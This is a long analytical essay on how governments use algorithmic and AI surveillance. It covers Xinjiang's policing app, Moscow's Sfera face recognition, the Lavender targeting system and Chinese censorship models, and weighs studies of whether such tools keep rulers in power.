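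The same official described a quiet form of refusal. When the system lost track of a villager, officers would visit him and ask whether he had been working in the fields and had gone nowhere. If he said yes, they wrote that everything was fine. The official could not say whether they did this out of conscience or exhaustion, since nobody could have finished all the checks properly anyway.

This is only one person's account, and it suggests that officers became lenient after they had already filled the camps. Being lenient was also risky, because the app records an officer's location and scores his performance, and the crackdown targeted officials whom the authorities thought disloyal, especially those from ethnic minorities. Part of the app's purpose is to supervise the officers who use it, so its designers evidently did not assume that officers would obey.

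Officials have since also used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes. According to a procurement document from January 2020, CETC built a similar platform, worth nearly US\$43 million, in the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim population.

### Why a crude flag can be useful to a ruler

Chinese officials say that their systems target criminals "with precision". A simple sum shows how hard that would be even with much better technology. Take an invented population of 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organising protests. The system flags 90% of the organisers, and by mistake it also flags 1% of everybody else:

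$$0.90 \times 1{,}000 = 900, \qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}000 = 99{,}990$$

Of the 100,890 people flagged, fewer than one in a hundred is an organiser, because organisers make up only one in 10,000 of the population. The seller could still truthfully advertise the system as 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of the population correctly. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or roughly one innocent person in 11,000.

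A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose an investigator interviews everyone flagged, with the same error rates as the machine. She confirms 810 of the organisers and about 1,000 of the others, so nearly half of the people left on her list are organisers. But she has to do more than 100,000 interviews and be free to let people go. If an officer must intern everyone he cannot clear, most of this benefit is lost.

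No fair court would convict anyone on a flag that is wrong 99 times out of 100, but a ruler might still find it useful. If he arrested 100,890 people at random, about 1% of the population, he would catch about ten organisers. If he arrested the same number flagged by the system, he would catch 900, which is nine-tenths of them.

The decision can be written as an inequality. Let $b$ be what the ruler gains from removing one organiser, and $c$ what it costs him to punish one innocent person. Arresting everyone on the list is worthwhile to him if

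$$900\,b > 99{,}990\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b > 111\,c$$

Courts, newspapers and elections make $c$ large, as the Robodebt settlements showed. A ruler who faces none of these can treat $c$ as close to zero, so almost any rule that beats chance is good enough for him.

But $c$ is never quite zero, because camps cost money and every innocent prisoner has relatives with a new grievance. Punishing the innocent can also weaken the threat to everyone else. In the example, organising raises a person's risk of arrest from 1% to 90%, which gives her a strong reason to stay at home. If the system flagged 80% of ordinary people, staying at home would hardly protect her. This calculation doesn't show whether such systems reduce unrest in practice.

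In Xinjiang, the authorities targeted a much larger share of the population than in the example. Human Rights Watch says credible estimates put up to a million people in the camps, nearly 8% of the region's Turkic Muslims.

### Moscow's cameras

The Moscow police had an easier problem, because they were mostly looking for people they had already identified. Sfera, the face-recognition system in the Moscow metro, compares passengers' faces with photographs on a watch list. False matches against a short list are much rarer than households with unusual electricity bills, but they do happen. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* mentions Sergey Mezhuyev, whom police detained in the metro in October 2020 after a false match.

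Sania and colleagues describe Sfera as a system that the city introduced to let passengers pay their fares by face and then turned against dissenters. The dates don't quite fit this account. Moscow launched payment by face in October 2021. Nine months earlier, as Reuters (2021) reported, police had used face recognition in the metro to stop Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, on his way to an anti-government rally. They questioned him for four hours, so he missed the rally. He noticed that their picture of him came from his social media profile. The payment scheme may have made the cameras easier to justify, but the police did not need it to start making arrests.

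*The stalker state* (2023), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political repression, includes court papers that describe the steps from alert to detention. In one case, two officers testified that a Sfera operator texted them at about one in the afternoon on 22 August 2022 to say that a woman on the system's list for taking part in a rally had just entered Novoperedelkino station. The officers asked her to leave the train and took her to the police. In another case, an officer received an operator's alert about a man at 19:44, and police had seized him on the platform by 19:46. He had been on the list since 21 September 2022, the day the government announced a mass draft for the war in Ukraine.

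OVD-Info knows of at least 595 cases in which the authorities used face recognition against dissenters. It classes 141 of them as preventive, meaning that police detained people in case they protested, whether or not anybody had planned a protest. Sania and colleagues describe these 141 as detentions for taking part in protests, which leaves out that they were preventive. According to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, police made 37 of them on Victory Day, 9 May, and 43 on Russia's national day, 12 June, so more than half fell on two public holidays.

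The figure is probably too low, since it includes only cases OVD-Info learned of. It also relies partly on what officers told the people they stopped. For *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in Moscow metro stations. All but one had understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 had heard officials mention Sfera.

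Before the cameras were installed, a protester who got home safely had usually escaped punishment. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) quotes the director of its Moscow office, who said that the main risk used to be a beating or an arrest at the rally, but now the state knows who was there and can come for them at any time. The number of officers at a rally no longer limits how many people the police can punish for it, because they can arrest a few each day for months afterwards.

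The officers who make the arrests may not know what the person has done. When police stopped the journalist Ivanov as he entered the metro, they knew only that Sfera had flagged him, not why. The International Press Institute's *Russia* reports that the system had matched his face to a photograph from his own news outlet's Telegram channel. An officer who doesn't know the reason for an arrest can't judge whether it is wrong. Dutch officials had the same difficulty with childcare risk scores, but they were at least supposed to look into a case before anyone suffered for it.

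Russian courts have not provided a check either. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits against preventive detentions with OVD-Info's help. In every case OVD-Info knew of by August 2023, the court of first instance had ruled for the police. Moscow's transport department refused to tell a court the legal status of the people on the Sfera lists, because this might disclose how its security equipment worked. People who appealed against punishment for protesting did slightly better. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* found that about 90% of 153 appeals against guilty outcomes failed.

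In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a political prisoner. Police found a video of it online and arrested him in a metro car days later. He did not win his case in Russia, but in July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The police file contained no record of face recognition, but the court inferred from the circumstances that police had used it. Russia no longer complies with the court's judgments.

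### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army's Unit 8200 developed the Lavender system to identify militants in Gaza and recommend them as targets. Nearly everything publicly known about its use comes from investigative reporting, chiefly Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*, which Sania and colleagues summarise.

Its developers used positive-unlabelled learning, which, unlike most of the rules in Xinjiang, is a form of machine learning. They start with some known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. The program learns which characteristics are more common among the known militants, then scores everyone else by resemblance. The characteristics reportedly included changing phones or addresses every few months. Civilians in a war also lose their phones and flee their homes, so such changes are a less useful clue than they might be in peacetime.

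The reports give an error rate of 10%, which probably means that one in ten of the people flagged was not a militant. If the program had instead wrongly flagged 10% of all civilians in Gaza, which has about two million people, it would have listed nearly 200,000 civilians and been useless for choosing targets.

Analysts were supposed to check each name. According to the same reporting, they had performance standards to meet, so they spent about 20 seconds on each name and confirmed only that the target was a man. At that speed, one analyst could approve 1,000 names in less than six hours. If 100 of those names were mistakes, and 90 of the 100 were men, the check would remove 10 people and pass the other 90, because confirming that a target is a man cannot catch a civilian man, however careful the analyst is.

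The army denies that Lavender replaced its analysts' judgement. In a statement that *The Guardian* published in April 2024, it said that analysts verify that each target meets the criteria in international law and the army's directives. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require a proper review that its analysts then skip. To settle the matter, an independent investigator would need to see the review records, including how long each review took. The army has reportedly stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure, but this is unconfirmed.

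If the reporting is right, people had to approve Lavender's targets but hardly checked them. The officials in Xinjiang who asked leading questions were also careless, but that tended to free people. In Gaza the quick answer was to approve the target for an air strike, which no appeal can reverse.

### Six systems compared

In June 2026, Sania and colleagues compared these three systems with Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, American licence-plate cameras and British face-recognition vans. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea and its public justification to testing, oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that help a government coerce people or avoid being held to account.

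The licence-plate cameras are part of a network that Flock Safety, a private company, runs in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers, which include businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data, and police can search it. Officers have to log a reason for each search, but often write one too vague to audit. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get round state laws that restrict the data. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. No single authority runs the network, so it would be harder than Xinjiang's platform for a ruler to take over or a reformer to shut down. Flock was still growing in 2026, when it opened an office in Boston.

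In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list. Britain has no specific law on face recognition, only a patchwork of recommendations, and auditors from the University of Essex found that operators had wide discretion over how to use it. An earlier trial at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff showed the base-rate problem when a police system wrongly matched about 2,000 people with possible criminals, according to the BBC. The software has the same weakness as systems elsewhere, but those people were not sent to camps, because Britain's courts and newspapers limit what the police can do with a bad match.

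Sania and colleagues conclude that the features that enable authoritarian practices appear in both democracies and autocracies, and that the effect does not depend on highly capable models. The second conclusion is well supported, at least for Xinjiang, where rules simple enough for a clerk to apply helped fill the camps. The authorities needed access to everybody's records and enough obedient officials.

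The first conclusion is easier to misread because Sania and colleagues deliberately left the features that restrain a system, such as an independent court, for later research. A study of only the dangerous features will naturally find them in Britain as well as in China, and it can't show how much the restraints matter. The researchers also chose systems with enough public documentation in English and examined most of their sources in July and August 2025, so secret systems and most changes in 2026 are missing. None of the six systems depended on a highly capable model, so the comparison can't show how much more a ruler could do with one.

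## Whether machine surveillance keeps rulers in power

The police in Xinjiang and Moscow used machines to find and detain people, but even many arrests don't show that a ruler is safer. Arrests may remove the organisers of the next protest or give their relatives a reason to join it. It is hard to measure which effect is larger, because police tend to buy surveillance equipment where there is already unrest. A simple comparison of cities could therefore find the most unrest where the police have the most equipment, even if the equipment reduces unrest.

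### Face recognition and the weather

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) got round this problem for China. They took 9,267 cases of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from the world's news. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with companies that make face-recognition systems, and found about 28,000 from police and other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

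Security agencies made more of these purchases after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government between province and county. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

To learn whether the software reduced later unrest, the researchers needed something that makes protest more or less likely but has nothing to do with the police. They used the weather. People in two cities may be equally angry on the same day, but a thunderstorm over one of them can change whether anyone goes out. A statistical procedure picked, from 18 measures such as rain, thunder and air pressure, the combinations that best predicted local unrest, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere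 in China. The researchers then asked whether weather that favoured protest produced less of it where the police already had more face recognition. In simplified form, their model is

$$U = a + bW + cA + d\,(W \times A)$$

Here $U$ is unrest in a prefecture in one quarter, $W$ is how much the weather favoured unrest, and $A$ is the stock of face-recognition contracts the security agencies had signed by the quarter before, all in standard deviations from the average. Raising $W$ by one unit changes $U$ by $b + dA$. The basic estimates were 0.92 for $b$ and −0.23 for $d$. So one more unit of favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of contracts, but by only 0.69, or 25% less, where the stock was one standard deviation higher. The reduction was more than half when the police had bought surveillance cameras to go with the software, though cameras alone made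 no difference.

This is good but not overwhelming evidence that face recognition reduced unrest. The researchers ran the model with four sets of controls, and with two of them $d$ just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Also, the stock of software is not close to random, as the weather is. A prefecture with a lot of software might also have a harsher police chief, who would have stopped protests anyway. Beraja and colleagues tested some explanations of this kind. They found that face recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, and that neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result.

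Another worry is that cities good at watching people may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in how sensitive they are.

A year after buying the software, police departments were also hiring fewer people and assigning more of their recruits to desks instead of patrols. If that continues, there will be fewer officers on the street who could choose to ignore what they see, so some human checks will disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

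The companies also benefited. Two years after a firm's first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a loop in which the regime pays for a tool of control, the payment and the police data help the firm innovate, and the regime can then buy a better tool. They measured most of this loop but did not show that newer products suppress unrest better than older ones. They also say that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability.

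### From buying support to making arrests

A ruler can also prevent protest by spending money on people. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that how much he spends depends on whether he can identify his radical opponents. These radicals would organise a protest, and a much larger number of moderates might join it. If he can't tell the two groups apart, he can pay for clinics, pensions and farm support for everybody. This won't win over the radicals, but it keeps the moderates from joining them. If he can identify the radicals, it is cheaper to lock them up.

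Suppose a county can prevent a protest for certain by spending 10 million yuan on a clinic. Arresting the radicals costs only 3 million, but it works only if the police find the right people, which happens with probability $p$. If they fail, the protest costs the government 20 million. Arrests are cheaper on average when

$$3 + 20(1-p) < 10, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.65$$

If a database raised $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the county would therefore lose its clinic, even though discontent there had not changed.

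Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's police ministry proposed in 1998. The first phase connected population records to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Because places got the system at different times, Xu could compare changes in spending and arrests where it was finished with changes elsewhere over the same years.

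Counties that had finished the first phase spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts. Their spending on welfare and farming rose less than it did elsewhere. The total shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the counties hadn't simply moved money from one budget to the other. The number of recorded political prisoners nearly doubled in the pilot counties after the cameras arrived.

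The near doubling is small in absolute terms. An average county recorded only 0.13 new political prisoners a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, or some 63 people a year across all 660 places. The true number must be higher, since the records include only cases that human rights groups heard about. A few arrests may also be enough in a county of half a million people if they are the right ones, as the theory implies. But Xu measured only what officials did once they had better information. The data can't show that these prisoners would have organised anything, that fewer protests followed, or that the information kept officials safe.

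By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already caught most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. Only the first explanation would be good news for a ruler, and the data couldn't distinguish between the two.

### How fear gets into the data

Long before computers, rulers struggled to learn what their subjects really thought. Simulmatics ran into this difficulty when it questioned wary villagers in Vietnam. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that AI has the same problem, because the more repression there is, the less useful information the training data contain.

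Fear first changes what people do. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models each person as choosing how much dissent to express, given how much she wants to dissent, how bold she is and how likely she thinks punishment is. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 400 oppose the governor. While the police ignore what people write online, 360 of the opponents criticise him and 40 praise him to be safe. After the police make some arrests, 40 criticise him and 360 praise him, though nobody has changed their mind.

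Suppose an engineer then uses these posts to train a model to find the governor's opponents, labelling critical posts as opposition and admiring ones as loyalty. Because the model learns to detect obedience rather than actual loyalty, it will class the 360 as loyal and count only 4% of the town as opponents, when the true figure is 40%.

Correct labels would help less than one might expect. Even if the engineer knew the real opinion of everyone in the training data, the posts of the 360 would look just like those of the 600 real supporters. If $q$ is the share of opponents who hide, the chance that a person who praises the governor actually opposes him is

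$$\frac{0.4\,q}{0.6 + 0.4\,q}$$

This is about 6% when $q$ is 0.1 and 37.5% when $q$ is 0.9. Without reading any posts, an official would guess 40%, so he learns almost nothing from the praise when $q$ is 0.9. Ten times as many posts from similar towns would let him measure the 37.5% more exactly but would not change it.

According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang tested the idea by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. He concluded that self-censorship can produce data bad enough to cripple automated censorship. The test concerned censorship software, though, and did not show that any government had lost control because of the problem.

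A ruler can reduce the problem by frightening people less. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how Chinese censors concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action, so the government can still use the internet to learn what people think. Xu adds that rulers have a reason to keep most arrests quiet, so that others go on talking. This would keep $q$ low in the invented town, but arrests kept secret would not deter other people.

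Wiener thought people were safe from the governing machine as long as they remained too varied to predict. The information problem also protects them, but in a different way. Fear makes the 1,000 residents look alike in the data, though they differ as much as ever. The machine can therefore predict very well what they will post, but it can predict little about what they would do if they stopped being afraid.

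But people who hide their views from the ruler also hide them from one another, as in the game of the ten citizens. An opponent in the town sees 960 people praising the governor and 40 criticising him, and may well think she is almost alone. This silence spoils the governor's data, but it also helps keep him in office. He has reason to worry only if something suddenly shows the 360 hidden opponents how many they are.

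### The calibration dilemma

China came close to such a moment in November 2022, when crowds in several cities protested pandemic lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use these protests in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* to argue that AI will never give rulers the control they hope for.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that because a predictive system gives each person a score, somebody has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. Take an invented city of a million people with 100 protest organisers. A low threshold might flag 90 of the organisers but also 50,000 other people, which would anger thousands who are innocent. A high threshold might flag only 200 other people but miss 80 of the organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They think it makes governments tighten control at tense moments and then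 abruptly loosen it when people react, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash".

China's Health Code is their main example. During the pandemic, it gave people a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest about a banking scandal. After protests that November, the government announced a sweeping relaxation of pandemic rules on 7 December.

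The case shows that a rigid digital rule can give millions of people the same grievance at once, which is a serious danger for a ruler. It is weaker evidence about how well machines predict dissent. The Health Code was meant to find infections, and the red codes in Henan were not prediction errors, because officials apparently knew exactly whom they were stopping. People would also have hated lockdowns enforced on paper, and the government was already under economic strain. The Communist Party stayed in power after the protests and punished some of the protesters.

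Anastasopoulos and Lian say better AI would not solve the problem. Real threats are so rare that most flags will be false, as in the earlier calculation about 10 million people. Citizens also adapt by wearing masks, leaving their phones at home or writing in code, so a model trained on last year's behaviour goes out of date. Officials distort their reports, hiding incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell the systems also have reasons to overstate how well they work.

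The point about rarity proves less than claimed. Every predictive system needs a threshold, but a model that flagged 90 organisers and only 200 other people would leave a ruler with little to worry about, and the arithmetic doesn't rule out such a model. The points about adaptation and distorted reports are stronger because they give reasons why a model might never become that accurate.

### Whether it is enough that people feel watched

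All this assumes that the ruler needs to know who his opponents are. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could look at any prisoner at any time. He didn't have to watch everyone, because prisoners couldn't tell when he was looking. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI frightens people into obedience well beyond what governments can monitor, but they call this a "panopticon bluff" that can collapse once people see the system fail.

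Iran is their strongest case. The government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, so the cameras evidently had not deterred them. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and the number of dead may have exceeded thirty thousand.

In calmer conditions, people's belief that they are being watched does seem to matter. A talk by Xu, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), drew on an experiment, a national survey and the effects of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Xu concluded that digital surveillance discourages political participation and can spread quickly because people barely notice it.

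Later work makes that second conclusion less certain. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments in China with more than 2,000 respondents. They asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places, and told some respondents about the state's aim of controlling people. They argue that people weigh risks against benefits, and may accept one kind of surveillance and reject another once the risks are clear to them. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they also watch each other, but that the effect fades as people get used to being monitored and revise their estimate of the risk.

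These studies measure attitudes and everyday obedience, not unrest. But the fading fits one of the results from Chinese prefectures, where cameras reduced unrest only when combined with software that could identify people by their faces. People can see a camera, so if feeling watched were enough, cameras alone should have reduced unrest. This suggests that a government must make some real arrests for the bluff to work, though it is only weak evidence, because residents may have assumed that nobody looked at the footage.

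To deter opposition, a ruler has to identify people after they act often enough to keep the threat of punishment believable. He doesn't have to predict their behaviour. He may also want to know what people really think, so he can judge whether his next policy will start a revolt, but the fear that helps his police makes that information unreliable.

### Whether richer data would solve the problem

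Most people can disguise what they write more easily than where they go, what they buy and whom they call. Suppose half of the 360 hidden opponents in the invented town regularly visit a certain café, as do 10% of the 600 supporters, and phone records show the governor who goes there. The café's regulars then include 180 of these opponents and 60 supporters, so 75% of this group oppose him. From their posts alone, he would have estimated 37.5%.

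Then word gets out, and only 54 of the hidden opponents still go. Fewer than half of the 114 customers are now opponents, so being a customer is a much weaker sign of opposition, as Anastasopoulos and Lian would expect. But 126 opponents have also stopped meeting one another. The governor wanted that, so people's efforts to avoid detection can make his position safer even when they make his data worse.

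Yang reports in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable for AI that other governments use for repression. This makes sense because a model can learn what criticism looks like from people who aren't afraid to write it. Yet Yang says in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. The two claims are compatible, because posts from democracies can teach a model to recognise a sarcastic post in China but can't show what someone who posts only praise really thinks.

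So richer data probably help most when the police need to recognise something a person has said or done. Even Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI works well for confirming a known suspect's identity, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human officers. They doubt it can search millions of people for a future opponent the police know nothing about.

### What the measurements support in different regimes

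The evidence is strongest for a stable one-party state with well-funded police, because Xu and Beraja and colleagues both studied China. Face recognition there probably reduced local unrest, and an earlier surveillance system probably led officials to arrest more activists and expand welfare more slowly. Neither result shows that the Communist Party would otherwise have lost power. Both concern older systems, since Xu's data end in 2017 and the police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied end in 2019.

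In autocracies that hold elections, there is better evidence that machine surveillance harms opponents than that it helps rulers. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and used a simple program called Maisanta to send the list to government offices. Xu cites research that found that the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The government already had a list of names, so the program did not need to predict anyone's opinions. These figures don't show whether the punishment helped Chávez stay in office. Likewise, the counts of people detained in the Moscow metro don't show whether the detentions helped keep Russia's rulers in power.

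Iran shows that cameras may not prevent a mass revolt. This doesn't refute Xu's theory, which Xu limited to stable dictatorships that don't rely mainly on income such as oil money. A government close to collapse may shoot into crowds whether or not it knows who is in them.

Neither study included a democracy. Xu argues that elected leaders need surveillance less to learn what citizens think, because critical newspapers and election results already tell them. They also face more resistance when they try it. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Congress restricted it. An elected government might still be able to use such systems to stay in office, but the Chinese results are a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

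*How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, mentions a few earlier studies of how long regimes last and how often people protest against them, and calls for more comparisons between countries. Until there are more, it would be a mistake to assume that the results found in China will hold wherever the same software is used. A government that imports face recognition from a Chinese firm does not get the population records and ticket checks that China's police spent years connecting.

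## Language models that read, predict and persuade, 2023 to 2026

The Chinese studies of face recognition and surveillance databases cover years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show what a ruler could do with software that reads and writes. Dubarle saw two obstacles to a governing machine, the volume of information and the instability of forecasts about people. Language models have nearly removed the first. They have also improved forecasting, though in ways that help a government less than one might expect. It is much less clear whether they can persuade a population or keep information from it.

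### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Suppose a government holds the text messages of 10 million people, each of whom sends 100 a day. An average message is 20 tokens long. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and developers charge for their models by the token. At US\$0.10 per million tokens, an assumed price in the range that developers have charged for small models, the daily bill in US dollars is

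$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times 20}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.10 = 2{,}000$$

A better model at thirty times the price would cost US\$60,000 a day, which even a poor country could find.

Human readers would cost far more. If each read 8,000 messages a day, one every 3.6 seconds in an eight-hour shift, the government would need 125,000 of them. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, sampled 100 Chinese job advertisements for online censors and found that the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about US\$420 to US\$840. At those wages the readers would cost between US\$52 million and US\$105 million a month, compared with about US\$60,000 for the small model.

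The government would save a little less than that, because people have to review the messages the model flags. If the model wrongly flags one message in a thousand, it produces a million false alarms a day. A reviewer who spends a minute on each can clear 480 in a shift, so the government needs about 2,100 reviewers, whose pay is roughly 15 to 30 times the cost of the model. Still, the number of people who might ignore a message or warn its sender falls from 125,000 to 2,100, and those 2,100 see only the messages the model has flagged.

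Collecting the messages is now harder than reading them. Some apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, and a model is no use to a government that can't get the text. A company that runs an unencrypted service already has the text, and any state that can order the company to hand it over can get it too. Reading messages with models also doesn't solve the ruler's information problem, because frightened people leave out what he would most like to read.

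### What governments are known to have done

The fullest evidence comes from China, where the law makes internet companies responsible for censoring their users. Ryan and colleagues describe how Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built AI systems to do this, and how large firms now sell such tools to smaller ones. Baidu's software first sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues. Human reviewers then handle satire, coded language and other borderline cases, and engineers use the reviewers' decisions to train the model further. Baidu says that the platform logs every decision and that managers check samples, which would make it risky for a reviewer to let a post through out of sympathy.

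Much of this account relies on the companies' own descriptions of their products, which are better evidence of what they sell than of how well it works. The job advertisements are more convincing evidence of how well it works. Companies were still looking for reviewers with "political acumen" in 2025, so the software probably lacked it. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers as the technology improves.

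Speakers of small languages have had some accidental protection because Chinese commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. Companies can make little money from so few customers, but the state is paying to close the gap. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its stated goals is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". This research plan doesn't show that the police already have a working system.

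A leaked dataset of unknown origin suggests the same thing. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley. He thought a language model trained on instructions like those in the dataset would be significantly more efficient and discriminating than keyword filters and manual review.

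OpenAI's reports on misuse of its products add a few cases. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), one group used ChatGPT to write marketing material for a social media monitoring tool. The group claimed that people had used the tool to send reports of protests to the Chinese security services. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, such users typically asked ChatGPT to help design or advertise monitoring tools, not to do the monitoring. The pattern had changed little by June 2026. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy and also asked for help designing monitoring systems.

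These reports establish that people want such tools. They can't show how widely people use them, because OpenAI sees only activity on its own service. A security agency that runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves no record there.

American agencies instead buy bulk data about people from commercial brokers, as a report for the intelligence agencies acknowledged in 2023. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, says the purchases are entirely legal and explains how such data can identify the owner of an anonymous social media account. Having once used the account to log in to a delivery service may be enough.

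Ball then imagines how an administration might use this. In his scenario, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months building believable histories, then join the private chat groups where people organise protests against immigration raids. The government learns the names and meeting places before the protests begin. Ball calls this hypothetical, but argues that all the technology is already in wide use, so only policy and budgets stand in the way. The low cost of reading messages with language models makes that plausible, but the scenario isn't evidence that any American agency has built such a system.

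Ball, who worked on the reporting of Edward Snowden's disclosures, also suggests why earlier mass surveillance did so little. After the disclosures, the National Security Agency, which had spent billions of dollars, could point to only one case, a US\$8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball thinks the agency had collected far more than it could analyse. That is probably part of the explanation, and language models do remove that limit. But the agency may also have found little because there were very few terrorists in the data, and faster reading wouldn't change that.

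### Asking a model to answer for the public

A government could use a language model to predict how people would react to a policy. A researcher describes someone to the model, for example a 54-year-old Catholic electrician in a small town, and asks it to answer a survey question as that person would. Unlike Simulmatics, which had real interviews on the same topics, a language model has to extrapolate from text.

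Tests of language models that simulate survey respondents have had mixed results. In 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Joon Sung Park and his colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The model predicted those people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Researchers at Columbia University had much less success in 2025, when they built simulated versions of survey participants from the participants' answers to some 500 questions and compared the two in 19 new studies. The average correlation between simulated and real answers was about 0.2, so the simulations accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people.

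The tests differed in how closely they resembled the information the model already had. A long interview about someone's life covers much of what a general survey asks, while the Columbia studies tested the simulations on situations unlike the earlier questions. A government considering an untried policy would be closer to the Columbia case.

Errors about individuals matter less to a campaign that needs only the average for a large group. But simulated answers tend to vary less than real ones, so a model can get the average right and still undercount people with extreme views, the group a nervous ruler most wants to count. He would also have trouble building the simulations, because they require honest interviews.

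### AI forecasters and the Metaculus Cup

Forecasting real events is a stricter test, because a model can't have been trained on answers that don't exist yet. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting competition platform, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that models could pass them by mid-2027. By July, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on its own set of questions. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants.

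The best systems are language models with extra tools. Some combine models from several companies, assign them different parts of a question and have them debate the answer. Builders can also give a system only the information available on some past date, have it forecast an event whose outcome they know, then change its instructions and run it again, which is impossible with a person. The systems' speed also helps. For one question, a system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

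*Tetlock Among the Machines* was written by someone who works with one of the AI forecasting companies and might be expected to talk up its results, but it compares the tournaments to exhibition matches and does not treat them as strict head-to-head tests. Research published in 2015 found that the best human forecasters could judge events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Matching them is a real achievement, but 300 days is far shorter than the century over which Song Jian projected China's population.

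Dubarle's machine also had to compare policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on "if this, then what?" questions. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts still thought they trailed the best humans.

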